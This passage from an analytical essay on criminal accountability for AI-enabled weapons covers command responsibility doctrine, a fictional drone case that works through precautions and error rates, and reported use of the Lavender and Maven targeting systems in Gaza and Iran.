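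Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that an ordinary gun does not choose its targets. That distinction is fair, but it does not explain why choosing targets should make equipment a member of the armed forces.

Spadaro next argues that a superior must be able to punish subordinates or refer them to prosecutors, and nobody can do either to a machine. Reprogramming a weapon is not punishment, since it serves neither retribution nor deterrence. She concludes that a commander can never have effective control over a weapon in the sense the law requires. That conclusion goes too far, because the courts define effective control as the ability to prevent or punish, and a commander who can switch a weapon off can prevent what it would otherwise do.

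Her argument about the underlying crime is much stronger. According to a legal commentary she cites, the prevailing view is that superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, not for neglecting their own duties. The subordinate must therefore have committed a crime complete in all its elements, including the mental one. She answers the example of the mentally impaired soldier by arguing that the law excuses him because of an exceptional condition, whereas no machine can ever form a guilty mind. Treating the two alike would remove an element of the doctrine for a whole class of cases.

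Spadaro's position is more convincing under current law, at least under the Rome Statute. Buchan and Tsagourias's reading is possible, but a court would have to adopt a minority view of what command responsibility is and then extend it to machines.

### Liability through the human operator

Commanders remain responsible even if the analogy is rejected. The people who operate an autonomous weapon are subordinates in the ordinary sense, and so may be the people who program it. Spadaro therefore applies the usual duty to prevent crimes to the superior's dealings with them. The superior should make sure operators know how the weapon works, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. The superior can also limit where and for how long they use it, choose how much of the mission to automate, and obtain reports on what it has hit.

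The first time the weapon malfunctions and kills civilians, the operator has probably not committed a war crime, so the superior is not liable either. But Spadaro considers both of them on notice after that. If the superior knows, or should know, that a subordinate is going to commit a war crime with the faulty weapon, the superior must prevent it. This may mean going as far as "ordering the standing down of the system" until someone has reprogrammed or adjusted it. The phrase comes from the legal scholar Tim McFarland, who wrote a 2020 book on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict.

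The weakness is that the superior's liability now depends entirely on the operator's state of mind. The table below assumes that the superior has effective control, knows or should know of the first incident, and lets the weapon fly again uncorrected, after which it kills more civilians.

| Operator's state of mind at the second attack | Superior's liability if the weapon is the subordinate (Buchan and Tsagourias) | Superior's liability if only people are subordinates (Spadaro) |
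|---|---|---|
| Has not heard about the first incident | Liable | Not liable as a superior, because the operator committed no crime |
| Knows about it and suspects that it may happen again | Liable | Depends on whether suspicion is enough for the crime in question |
| Means to kill civilians, or is virtually certain that the weapon will | Liable | Liable, if the superior knew or should have known what the operator was about to do |

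A superior who keeps the incident report from the operator may therefore be less exposed to liability under superior responsibility than one who passes it on. Other law only partly corrects this bad incentive. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through somebody else who is not guilty, so a superior could be convicted of using an unsuspecting operator to kill civilians. But the superior would need the intent and knowledge that Article 30 requires, and someone who merely thinks another malfunction is likely does not have them. A court that applied the grave-breach rules in Additional Protocol I might convict more easily, because the ICRC's commentary interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness.

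The duty to keep the weapon out of use does not depend on whether it can be a subordinate. Spadaro notes that the rule of precautions applies alongside the law on superiors, and waiting until someone has found the cause of the fault is often a feasible precaution.

### Proposals to change the doctrine

Some lawyers would rather change the law to extend command responsibility to machines than stretch the existing law to cover them. Spadaro's main example of such a proposal is Peter Margulies's chapter *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017). She notes that states could make this change by amending the Rome Statute, adopting a new treaty, or changing their army manuals and military penal codes until customary law changed too.

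Spadaro opposes such a change because it would make anyone supposedly in control of a weapon liable for whatever it did. In her view, this would amount to a standard of criminal negligence and violate the principle of no punishment without fault. She quotes Crootof, who called it unjust to convict commanders for the actions of weapons that they "can neither predict nor punish".

Like Sparrow's argument, this objection is much weaker after the first incident. States could avoid most of it by making it a separate crime to reuse a weapon after a serious warning without taking reasonable steps to correct it. Courts could then punish the commander for his or her own decision without having to find that the weapon or its operator had committed a crime.

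James Kraska argued in 2021 for a broader idea of command accountability. According to Spadaro, this broader idea reflects how armed forces work in practice and includes administrative and other non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. It avoids the main problem because an army can relieve a commander who ignored a warning without proving an underlying crime. But it relies on the army to act against its own officers, and after the Patriot shootdowns Central Command decided that no discipline was warranted.

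Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think commanders cannot meet the present "should have known" standard when AI-enabled systems carry out various tasks within a mission. They would ask instead whether the commander acted reasonably. For that test to work, armies would have to train their people in the circumstances and environments in which each weapon is permissible, so that other commanders could judge what a reasonable colleague would have done.

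They would also move some liability to the officials who review and approve weapons. If an approved weapon's violations were objectively foreseeable, those officials would be criminally liable and the commander would not. This makes sense for faults that proper testing would have revealed, such as the Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. It makes less sense once the weapon has killed civilians in the field, because the commander may then know more than the officials did when they approved it, and is usually the person best placed to stop it. Excusing the commander because the officials had also been careless would weaken the duty to intervene where it matters most.

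### The return of the "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, revive the idea of the machine as subordinate. Writing about decision-support systems, they propose that courts treat the software as a "digital subordinate". The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to make sure that the software is well designed and tested, and the duty to intervene would require the commander to monitor it and be able to override or halt it. They accept that nobody can discipline software, so they would direct discipline at the people responsible for it.

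This concession answers Spadaro's point about punishment, but it makes the underlying crime harder to identify. Scharf and Bazzy themselves write that AI lacks the capacity for intent. If so, software cannot commit a crime that requires intent, and the prosecution would still have to find a guilty human. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, because they all shape what the software recommends. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude most of these people because they lack effective control, and courts have consistently held that influence alone over subordinates is not enough.

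Scharf and Bazzy share the concern about punishing people without fault. They reject Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake's proposal for strict criminal liability, under which taking part in an AI-assisted military system would be enough for guilt. Williams and Westlake rely on an ICTY doctrine that makes members of a joint criminal plan liable for further crimes by other members. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the further crimes to be foreseeable, and that the International Criminal Court has never applied it.

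They propose instead treating the commander as an accessory to a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 for knowingly helping a group that attacked the village of Bogoro. He supplied weapons and other support but did not carry out the killings. They argue that a commander who knowingly relies on an AI system that makes unlawful attacks more likely could likewise be an accessory to those attacks.

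The comparison works best for a commander on notice, because an earlier incident is good evidence of what the commander knew. But Katanga helped people who intended to commit crimes, and the judges convicted him under a provision that requires a group acting with a common purpose. Software has no purpose to share, so its lack of a guilty mind is as much a problem for accessory liability as for superior responsibility.

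Other recent work leaves the dispute open. In *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, Oimann and Salatino (2024) find the doctrine's theoretical basis sound, and although its practical application worries them, they do not think this alone should rule it out. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons*, a March 2026 Lieber Institute post, still describes a "critical deficiency" in the law, because opaque and adaptive software makes intent or negligence very hard to prove.

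In 2025, the prosecutor's office at the International Criminal Court published a draft policy on cyber-enabled crimes. The ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers who practise at the Court, objected that the draft said too little about opaque AI systems and asked the office to explain how doctrines such as command responsibility apply to them. The final policy, issued on 3 December 2025, affirms that the Rome Statute applies fully to conduct in cyberspace, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). That principle does not decide whether a cyber weapon can be a subordinate, and the policy does not bind the Court's judges.

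## A worked example: a drone that mistakes civilian vehicles for targets

Whether or not a weapon can be a subordinate, the rules on attacks bind the people who launch it. The case below applies those rules to one weapon over five days. It is fictional, partly because armies rarely publish the error rates it needs. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) discusses a similar example, in which a weapon set to attack a tank hits a bus full of civilians.

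### The drone and the two buses

Two states that have ratified Additional Protocol I are at war. One of them has a new loitering drone, which circles over an area until its software recognises an armoured vehicle, then dives on it and explodes. In 1,000 test engagements, the software chose a wrong target once. An operator watches the video from each drone and can call off a dive until the last few seconds, but the drone does not wait for approval.

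A captain's company flies ten of these drones a day over a road behind the enemy's front line. The captain answers to the colonel who commands the brigade. On the second day, the 17th drone dives on a civilian bus and kills 12 passengers. The three drones still in the air destroy armoured vehicles, so the first 20 engagements include one wrong target. That evening the colonel reads a report on the bus. Nobody knows why the software chose it. The captain plans to launch ten more drones over the same road in the morning, and the colonel agrees. On the fifth day, a drone hits a second bus and kills nine people.

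### Before the first launch

Article 57 of the Protocol first requires "constant care" to spare civilians during military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, points out that this duty is broader than the rest of the article, which covers only attacks. Military operations also include troop movements and other activity before combat. On that reading, the duty of care already applies when the colonel decides where to station the drone company and who will check what it hits.

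The more specific duties, to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which here means mainly the captain. The captain can't verify a particular vehicle before launch, because the drone has not yet found one, but can learn how reliably the software recognises vehicles and what kind of traffic uses the road.

Bo and colleagues think users of a weapon may assume that the people who developed and tested it acted in good faith. The captain could therefore rely on the test result, at least at first. Quéguiner notes that the duty to verify does not guarantee a correct result. The strike on the first bus does not by itself show that anyone had been careless.

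The captain might still have broken the rule by choosing the wrong time of day. Allied bombers in the Second World War attacked factories in occupied countries when the workers were away, and American forces in Iraq in 2003 tried to bomb cities at night, when the streets were empty. If the buses stop at dusk and the enemy's armour moves mostly after dark, flying by day was a breach from the first launch, whether or not a drone ever hit a bus.

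### The first strike

Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty also binds the people who carry out the attack, and it can apply after launch. Quéguiner describes a NATO pilot in 1999 who had already fired at a Yugoslav radar when he noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into some woods. Similarly, the drone operator must call off the dive if they recognise a bus. If the picture is too blurred, or the bus comes into view too late, the operator has not broken this rule because nothing has become apparent.

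The three drones still circling are a harder problem. Read literally, Article 57(2)(b) applies when the target of the attack turns out to be civilian, and the strike on the bus does not show that the next vehicle will be civilian too. Much depends on what counts as "an attack", since Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" without saying how many acts make up one attack.

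If the whole day's flight counts as one attack, the operators have just learned that this attack is hitting civilians, which is a strong reason to suspend it. But the army could then weigh the dead passengers against all the armoured vehicles destroyed that day. Quéguiner accepts such an overall assessment for some coordinated operations, such as destroying every bridge over a river, where destroying only a few would achieve little. Even then, he says, a tank driver who sees civilians sheltering under a bridge must at least hold fire and ask for confirmation.

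The broad reading has another difficulty. The Protocol forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town, or in a similar concentration of civilians, as a single objective. Bo and colleagues ask whether sending an autonomous weapon against several distinct targets without human authorisation is indiscriminate for the same reason, or lawful if the targets form part of one larger objective. States have not settled the question.

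If each strike is a separate attack, the next one needs its own precautions. The operators can now see that the software's judgment is not enough, and they can feasibly check it by looking at each target and calling off the dive unless they recognise an armoured vehicle. This reading seems closer to the wording of Article 49, and it stops the army from offsetting one strike against another. For the three drones, the result is much the same as under the broad reading, since the operators must either bring them back or check every target.

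NATO did something similar on 14 April 1999, after several attacks on a convoy in Yugoslavia that it believed was military. Planners began to doubt this because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys, so they suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew reported a mixture of military and civilian vehicles, and the planners cancelled further attacks. Quéguiner thinks they were right to stop but might still be liable, because they should have had those doubts before the first attacks.

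### If nobody can recall the drone

Suppose instead that the drones have no radio link after launch. The operators then cannot suspend an attack, and the law does not require them to do the impossible. The captain's decisions before launch therefore matter more: how large an area the drones will search, for how long, and which types of vehicle they will attack. According to Quéguiner, a state does not have to buy the most precise weapon on the market, but once it has that weapon, it must use it where practically possible. By the same logic, if the company also has drones with a radio link, it should use those over a road that buses use.

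The captain would still have options after the first bus. The three drones might have an hour of fuel left, enough time to broadcast a warning to stay off the road. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning would also alert the enemy's armoured units, which is a real disadvantage, but by then the drones are circling over traffic that the software is known to misidentify. The captain could also order the company to shoot the drones down, if it has a weapon that can.

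Nobody can recall the drones once they are launched, which is a reason to be more cautious about launching them the next morning. An operator with a radio link might catch a mistake in flight, but these drones have no link, so the launch is the last chance to prevent one.

### What one error in 20 tells the colonel

If the true error rate were one in 1,000, as in the tests, the chance of at least one error in 20 engagements would be:

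1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

Either the company was unlucky or the drone does worse over this road than it did in the tests. Bad luck is more plausible if many companies are using the drone, since one in 50 would be expected to have an error this early by chance. The colonel should therefore ask what has happened elsewhere. Several hundred engagements in similar traffic without a mistake would be reassuring.

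A new estimate of the error rate depends on how relevant the tests are. If each test engagement is as informative as a real one, the colonel can add the test and real engagements together, which gives two errors in 1,020 engagements, or about 0.2 per cent. If the conditions were so different that the 1,000 tests count as only 50 real engagements, they contribute 0.05 of an error, and the estimate is 1.05 errors in 70 engagements, or 1.5 per cent.

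The table shows what each error rate would mean for the next 40 engagements (four days) and the next 400 (40 days). The chance of at least one error in *n* engagements is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the error rate.

| Estimate of the error rate | At least one more error in 40 | At least one more error in 400 | Average number of errors in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (tests only) | 4% | 33% | 0.4 |
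| 0.2% (tests fully relevant) | 7.5% | 54% | 0.8 |
| 1.5% (tests worth 50 engagements) | 45% | 99.8% | 6 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that each estimate is the true rate and that engagements are independent. If the software's errors came from, say, the luggage racks on one company's buses, the errors will cluster on that company's route.

There are good reasons to discount the tests. Conditions on the road may differ from those on the test range, and Bo writes in her 2025 reply to Heller that armies do not always test both whether a system finds its targets and whether it leaves civilians alone.

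The amount of civilian traffic could explain the whole difference, even if the software works exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for an armoured one. On a test range with ten civilian vehicles for every armoured one, 1,000 engagements would involve about 10,000 civilian vehicles and about one mistake. On a road with 500 civilian vehicles for every armoured one, it would take only 20 engagements to reach the same numbers.

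If that is the explanation, engineers may not find any new fault, but the colonel can still reduce the risk by flying the drones where or when there is less civilian traffic.

### The decision to fly again

By the standard that the appeal judges applied to Strugar, the report on the bus is alarming enough to require further inquiry. But Article 57 applies to the morning's flights whether or not the inquiry has finished. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, and several precautions were possible overnight:

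- The operators could approve each target before the drone dives, or at least call off any dive on a vehicle they don't recognise.
- The company could fly only at night, or only over a stretch of road that civilians have left.
- The colonel could ask other units and the manufacturer about similar errors.
- The brigade could use another weapon or postpone the attacks.

Even a fairly inaccurate drone might be lawful to use if it flies only where there are no civilians. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, cites the view that a weapon unable to tell civilian objects from military ones is not unlawful by nature if it is intended for use only where and when civilian objects are known to be absent. Human approval might also work better here than it did in 2003, when a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado. That crew saw only a symbol on a screen and had little means of checking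 it, while a drone operator can see an image of the vehicle.

Correcting the software overnight has drawbacks. Bo and colleagues report some agreement that a state must repeat its legal review of a weapon after any modification that affects how the law applies to it. The 1,000 tests would also have been run on a version no longer in use.

Article 87(3) also requires the colonel to prevent a breach if aware that subordinates are about to commit one. The captain and the operators are subordinates, so this duty applies whether or not the drone counts as one too. If the captain plans to repeat the same flights with no new precautions, although effective ones are available, the captain is about to breach Article 57, and the colonel knows all the relevant facts. "Aware" is a higher standard than being on notice, and a vague rumour about the drones might not meet it. But this colonel read the report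 and, by approving the plan, also counts as someone who decided on the attack.

It is less clear whether the first strike was itself a breach, which would affect what the colonel must do about it. Some lawyers think the rules on attacks implicitly allow for honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta disagrees, and thinks a state that attacks civilians by mistake has still violated the prohibition on attacking them. The disagreement matters less for the second bus, because it would be difficult to call that mistake reasonable when the army had been warned and changed nothing.

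### The argument that the alternative is worse

The colonel's best defence is that other weapons would have killed more civilians. Article 57 supports this, because it requires attackers to choose the means that avoid or minimise civilian harm. If the brigade's only other option is artillery and the drone is safer than artillery even with its fault, grounding the drone could itself break the rule.

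Suppose that artillery kills 0.3 civilians on average for each engagement with an armoured vehicle, and that a drone kills 12 when it hits the wrong target and nobody otherwise. The drone is then safer as long as its error rate is below:

0.3 ÷ 12 = 2.5%

Over 40 engagements, artillery would kill 12 civilians on average. The drones would kill about one at an error rate of 0.2 per cent and about seven at 1.5 per cent. But if the tests don't predict performance in the field and the true rate is the 5 per cent seen so far, the drones would kill 24. The colonel can't tell from the 20 engagements alone which rate is right, because one error in 20 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 25 per cent. The comparison therefore depends largely on how far the colonel trusts the tests.

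The figure for artillery may be no better. An army that wants to rely on this argument would need to have counted the civilians its other weapons kill.

Even if its numbers were exact, the argument would not justify what the colonel did. It compares the drone only with artillery and leaves out the option of using the same drone with an operator approving each target, which would probably kill fewer civilians than either. Such an argument works only if the commander has considered the feasible alternatives, including waiting and restricting how the weapon is used, and has good reason to think each of them worse or impractical.

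The Protocol also prohibits any attack with a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, even if the alternative would do more harm. There is no agreed error rate at which a weapon falls under that prohibition. Bo asks whether it would be 50 or 70 per cent, and has no answer. She also quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who thinks that being right 99.9 per cent of the time, the rate this drone achieved in its tests, is "not good enough" if the army can't say how it applies the law in the remaining cases.

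The colonel could still lawfully launch the drones unchanged in some situations. For example, an enemy armoured column might be about to break into a town that the brigade is defending, with little civilian traffic left on the road and no time to approve targets one by one. That would justify launching the drones until the column is stopped, but not going back to ten a day afterwards.

### Whether the second strike is a war crime

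Gaeta rejects the defence that the drone, not any person, attacked the bus. A person who uses an autonomous weapon in a military attack performs the act of directing that attack. The weapon's failure makes no difference to this element of the crime, even if it hits civilians, just as it makes no difference when an ordinary missile goes astray. She mentions the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot who was convicted over a 2019 crash near Los Angeles that killed two people, although that driver had a duty to supervise the car.

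The remaining issue is the mental element, on which the two treaties differ. Gaeta explains that for the crime of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, the official Elements of Crimes require intent both to launch the attack and to make civilians its object. In 2014, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges confirmed the standard of virtual certainty from Bemba's case in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Lubanga's crimes concerned child soldiers, but the standard is general. On the estimates above, the chance that any particular drone would hit a civilian vehicle was between 0.2 and 5 per cent, far below virtual certainty, so the captain and the colonel are probably not guilty under the Statute.

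One figure in the table does look like virtual certainty. At an error rate of 1.5 per cent, the chance of another wrong strike in 400 engagements is 99.8 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that a colonel who accepts that estimate and orders 40 days of flights knows that drones will hit civilians. But this treats all the flights as one attack, and a court would probably consider each strike separately. The argument is also too broad, because any army that expects a long war can be virtually certain that some of its shells will hit civilians by mistake. And it works only if the colonel believed the higher estimate, since at 0.2 per cent the chance is barely better than even.

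A court applying Article 85 of the Protocol could convict more easily, because recklessness may be enough. The appeal judges in the Strugar case agreed with the ICRC's commentary on this point. Gaeta adds that the tribunal seems to have required intent only for the act of attacking, and to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians. Her example is the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces around Sarajevo.

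The colonel knew that a drone had hit a bus for reasons nobody understood, and sent more drones over the same road. The risk from each flight was small, but the brigade could have avoided most of it while giving up very little. These facts make a fairly strong but not certain case that the colonel was reckless. The colonel might reply that a 1.5 per cent chance of a mistake is normal in war, and there is no agreed acceptable rate to settle the matter.

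Some legal systems recognise a state of mind between these two, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result as likely and accepts it. Lawyers disagree about whether it satisfies the Rome Statute. According to Zamani, the Court declined in the Katanga case to extend liability to people who accept such a risk. Bo notes that neither treaty contains a separate war crime for attacks that fail to distinguish between civilians and military targets. International courts have prosecuted these as attacks on civilians, including in the International Criminal Court's case against Bosco Ntaganda. But the attackers usually took a risk rather than aiming at civilians, so if the Statute excludes risk-taking, most of these attacks fall outside it.

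### The operator who does not intervene

Suppose the operator of the drone that hit the second bus saw on the video that it was a bus, had five seconds to call off the dive, and did nothing. War crimes of unlawful attack are worded as positive acts, such as launching or directing an attack. Most national legal systems also allow a person to commit a crime by omission, and Bo sets out the conditions that usually apply:

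1. The person had a legal duty to act. The duty to suspend an attack under Article 57 probably counts, since most lawyers accept that it binds individuals.
2. The person was able to act.
3. The crime is defined by a result, such as a death. This fits Article 85 but not the Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians, which is complete once the attack has been directed at them.

Article 86 of the Protocol also requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there is a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

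If nobody can recall the drone, the operator cannot stop it and so cannot be liable for failing to do so. Bo argues in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) that losing this form of liability would leave unlawful attacks unpunished, and that states should adopt a treaty obligation to keep human control over such weapons. This gap in liability is narrower after a first incident, though, because the captain who launches another drone performs a positive act, which a court can judge without relying on omissions.

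### A breach without a crime

The colonel broke Article 57, and very probably Article 87(3), on the morning of the third day by letting the same flights go ahead. The breach was complete when the drones took off, and would have been even if they had never hit another bus. At an error rate of 1.5 per cent, they were slightly more likely than not to hit no more buses over those four days.

Since neglecting precautions is not in itself a war crime, what happens to the colonel after the second bus depends largely on which law the court applies:

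- Under the Rome Statute, the colonel is probably not guilty of attacking civilians, because the second strike was not virtually certain.
- Under Article 85 of the Protocol, or a national law that follows it, the colonel may be guilty if the court finds recklessness.
- Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and others leave negligence to military discipline, as Bo and colleagues report.

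The colonel might also be liable as the captain's superior, but only if the captain had the mental element of a crime, which is equally uncertain. No court has ruled on these questions. Bo wrote in 2025 that no one had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

The colonel's legal position would get worse with each further bus the drones hit. According to Bo and colleagues, a court can in principle treat a failure to take precautions as evidence that a commander intended to hit civilians. After two buses, most judges would probably conclude that the colonel was careless but meant to destroy armoured vehicles. If the same drones hit six buses on the same road, judges might begin to doubt that the colonel was only trying to hit armoured vehicles.

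## Lavender and Maven: targeting software with reported errors

The drones in the worked example chose their own targets. Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, and Maven, which American forces used against Iran in 2026, are decision-support systems, so a person approves each target. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, therefore accepts that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon.

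Human approval avoids the hardest problem in the dispute about whether a machine can be a subordinate, because the officer who approves a strike can commit a war crime and a commander can be held responsible for it. Investigators can ask what the officer knew, how long he or she looked at the target, and what instructions the commander gave. But the officer also has a plausible defence, because someone who honestly relies on a wrong recommendation from software has usually committed no crime. Criminal responsibility therefore depends largely on what officers and commanders knew about how often the recommendations were wrong.

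### How Lavender reportedly worked

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazines +972 and Local Call, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They described a process with five steps:

1. The military gave the software data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
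2. The software searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics, and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
4. An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
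5. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the man entered his family home. The air force then bombed the house, usually at night.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked, and found that it was right about 90 per cent of the time. According to Abraham, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

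The officers knew of several causes of error. Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways similar to militants. It also sometimes marked men who shared a militant's name and nickname. One officer said the most common cause was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Someone who worked with the data team said the training data included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to mark civilians.

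The army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, two of the officers said. One said the limit dropped to five after the first week and later rose again. For some senior commanders it was more than 100. Software also estimated how many civilians were in each house, by reducing the number of residents before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. A house that normally held ten people counted as five if the area was half empty. The estimate may be right on average but badly wrong for a particular house, because families who stayed often sheltered together. One officer told Abraham that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

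The accounts are not fully consistent. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which would mean it ended about when, according to others, the army began to rely on Lavender's lists. Nobody has published how many strikes followed from unchecked recommendations.

### What the Israeli military denies

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

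The denial that any software makes such predictions is hard to accept. +972 and Local Call obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the decisions. The claims about 20-second checks and fixed civilian allowances rest on accounts from anonymous officers. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test such claims without access to the systems.

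The army's answer would not necessarily clear its commanders. If the directives required a proper check and officers approved targets in 20 seconds, the officers were breaking the directives, and any commander who knew had a duty to enforce them. Strugar's gunners had also ignored standing orders.

### Whether a 10 per cent error rate is notice

All intelligence contains mistakes, so knowing that some targets will be wrong cannot be enough to put a commander on notice. Lavender's error rate was more specific, because it came from the army's own check of the system and measured one kind of error. Officers also knew where many of the errors came from. By the standard in Strugar's appeal, this information was probably alarming enough to require further inquiry, at least into whether officers were catching the mistakes. If the sources are right, they weren't, because checking that a target is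 male can't reveal that the software has wrongly marked a man.

Two of the officers defended the practice to Abraham. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. In earlier wars, the officers said, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after lengthy checks, and did not routinely track junior members. Many of these strikes would probably not have happened without the software, so comparing its judgment with a soldier's is a weak defence of them.

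The defence also implies notice of the errors, because accepting a risk requires knowing about it. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically", which describes people who knew about the errors and decided to tolerate them.

It is less clear whether the commanders were on notice of crimes, because an officer who sincerely believes a man is a militant commits no crime by approving the strike. That belief is harder to defend if the officer knows that one name in ten is wrong and does not look further, since the law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this rule. A court that accepts recklessness as sufficient for guilt could well convict. Under the Rome Statute's standard of virtual certainty, a one-in-ten chance of error falls far short for any single strike, although an officer who approved dozens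 a day could be almost certain that some were mistakes.

The senior commanders authorised the procedure, whereas Strugar failed to stop something he had not ordered. The prosecution could argue that the senior commanders ordered the attacks while aware of a substantial likelihood that some would be crimes. A one-in-ten chance might count as substantial, but it would have to be the chance of a crime, not of an honest error.

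The errors also affected proportionality. Killing a wrongly marked man brings no military advantage, so no number of civilian deaths alongside him can be proportionate. Under an allowance of 15 civilian deaths, one mistake could kill 16 civilians, including the man himself, and still appear to be within the limit.

Several measures could have reduced the risk:

- **Checking who had the phone.** Officers were already listening to voices to tell men from women. Comparing the voice with an earlier recording, where the army had one, would have caught some of the commonest errors.
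- **Repeating the sample.** On days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered the threshold. The people this added had lower scores, so the software was probably wrong about more of them, and the original 90 per cent did not apply.
- **Confirming that the target was at home.** One source described a strike at 3 a.m. on a man whom the army had last located at 8 p.m. He had moved, and the bomb hit two other families.
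- **Not bombing junior militants in their homes.** This would not have corrected the list, but a mistake would have been less likely to kill a whole family.
- **Spending longer on each name.** At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At half an hour each they take 18,500 hours, which 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in just over nine days. Those staffing figures are invented, and a thorough check might take much longer, but they suggest that the army could have done far more than it reportedly did.

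### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later research has mostly analysed Abraham's reporting without testing it. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, notes that the reports are difficult to verify, and argues that commanders need a better technical understanding of such software and enough time to check its recommendations. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

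In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) go further and conclude that the use of Lavender systematically and gravely violated international law. Rehak, a computer scientist, explains that the software learned from a small number of confirmed militants and a large population whose status nobody had established, so its score measures resemblance to the confirmed cases. He argues that the score could not have been a real justification for the strikes, because officers lowered the threshold whenever aircraft and bombs were available.

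That argument is strong when applied to the lowest-scoring targets and weaker for people near the top of the list. Rehak also says that an allowance of 15 to 20 meant at least 1,500 civilian deaths for every 100 junior targets. This misreads the allowance, which was a maximum, so the expected number would have been lower. The paper relies on anonymous military sources, including Abraham's, so it does not independently confirm what happened.

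New testimony from soldiers appeared in autumn 2026 in *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's abbreviation for the civilians it expects a strike to kill. In October, Haaretz published other veterans' accounts, which Common Dreams' *IDF Vets* summarises. One veteran said the army brought in reservists with no intelligence experience, who marked people for showing Hamas symbols on Facebook. This supports the claim that the army was attacking very junior people on thin evidence, and suggests that replacing the software with hurried, untrained people would not have solved the problem.

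In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, an essay that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the laws of war examine attacks one at a time and so reveal little when an army produces thousands of targets. This is too pessimistic about the law on superiors. The judges in Strugar's case relied on a pattern of similar errors, and a commander with figures for thousands of strikes is better placed to see such a pattern than one with figures for ten, provided somebody records the errors.

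### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

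American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which combines more than 150 sources of data, such as satellite images and drone video, to help staff choose targets and plan strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported that Maven used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. The article also cited Pentagon data showing that Maven recognised objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Those recognition errors probably had little to do with Minab, where the error seems to have been in a database entry.

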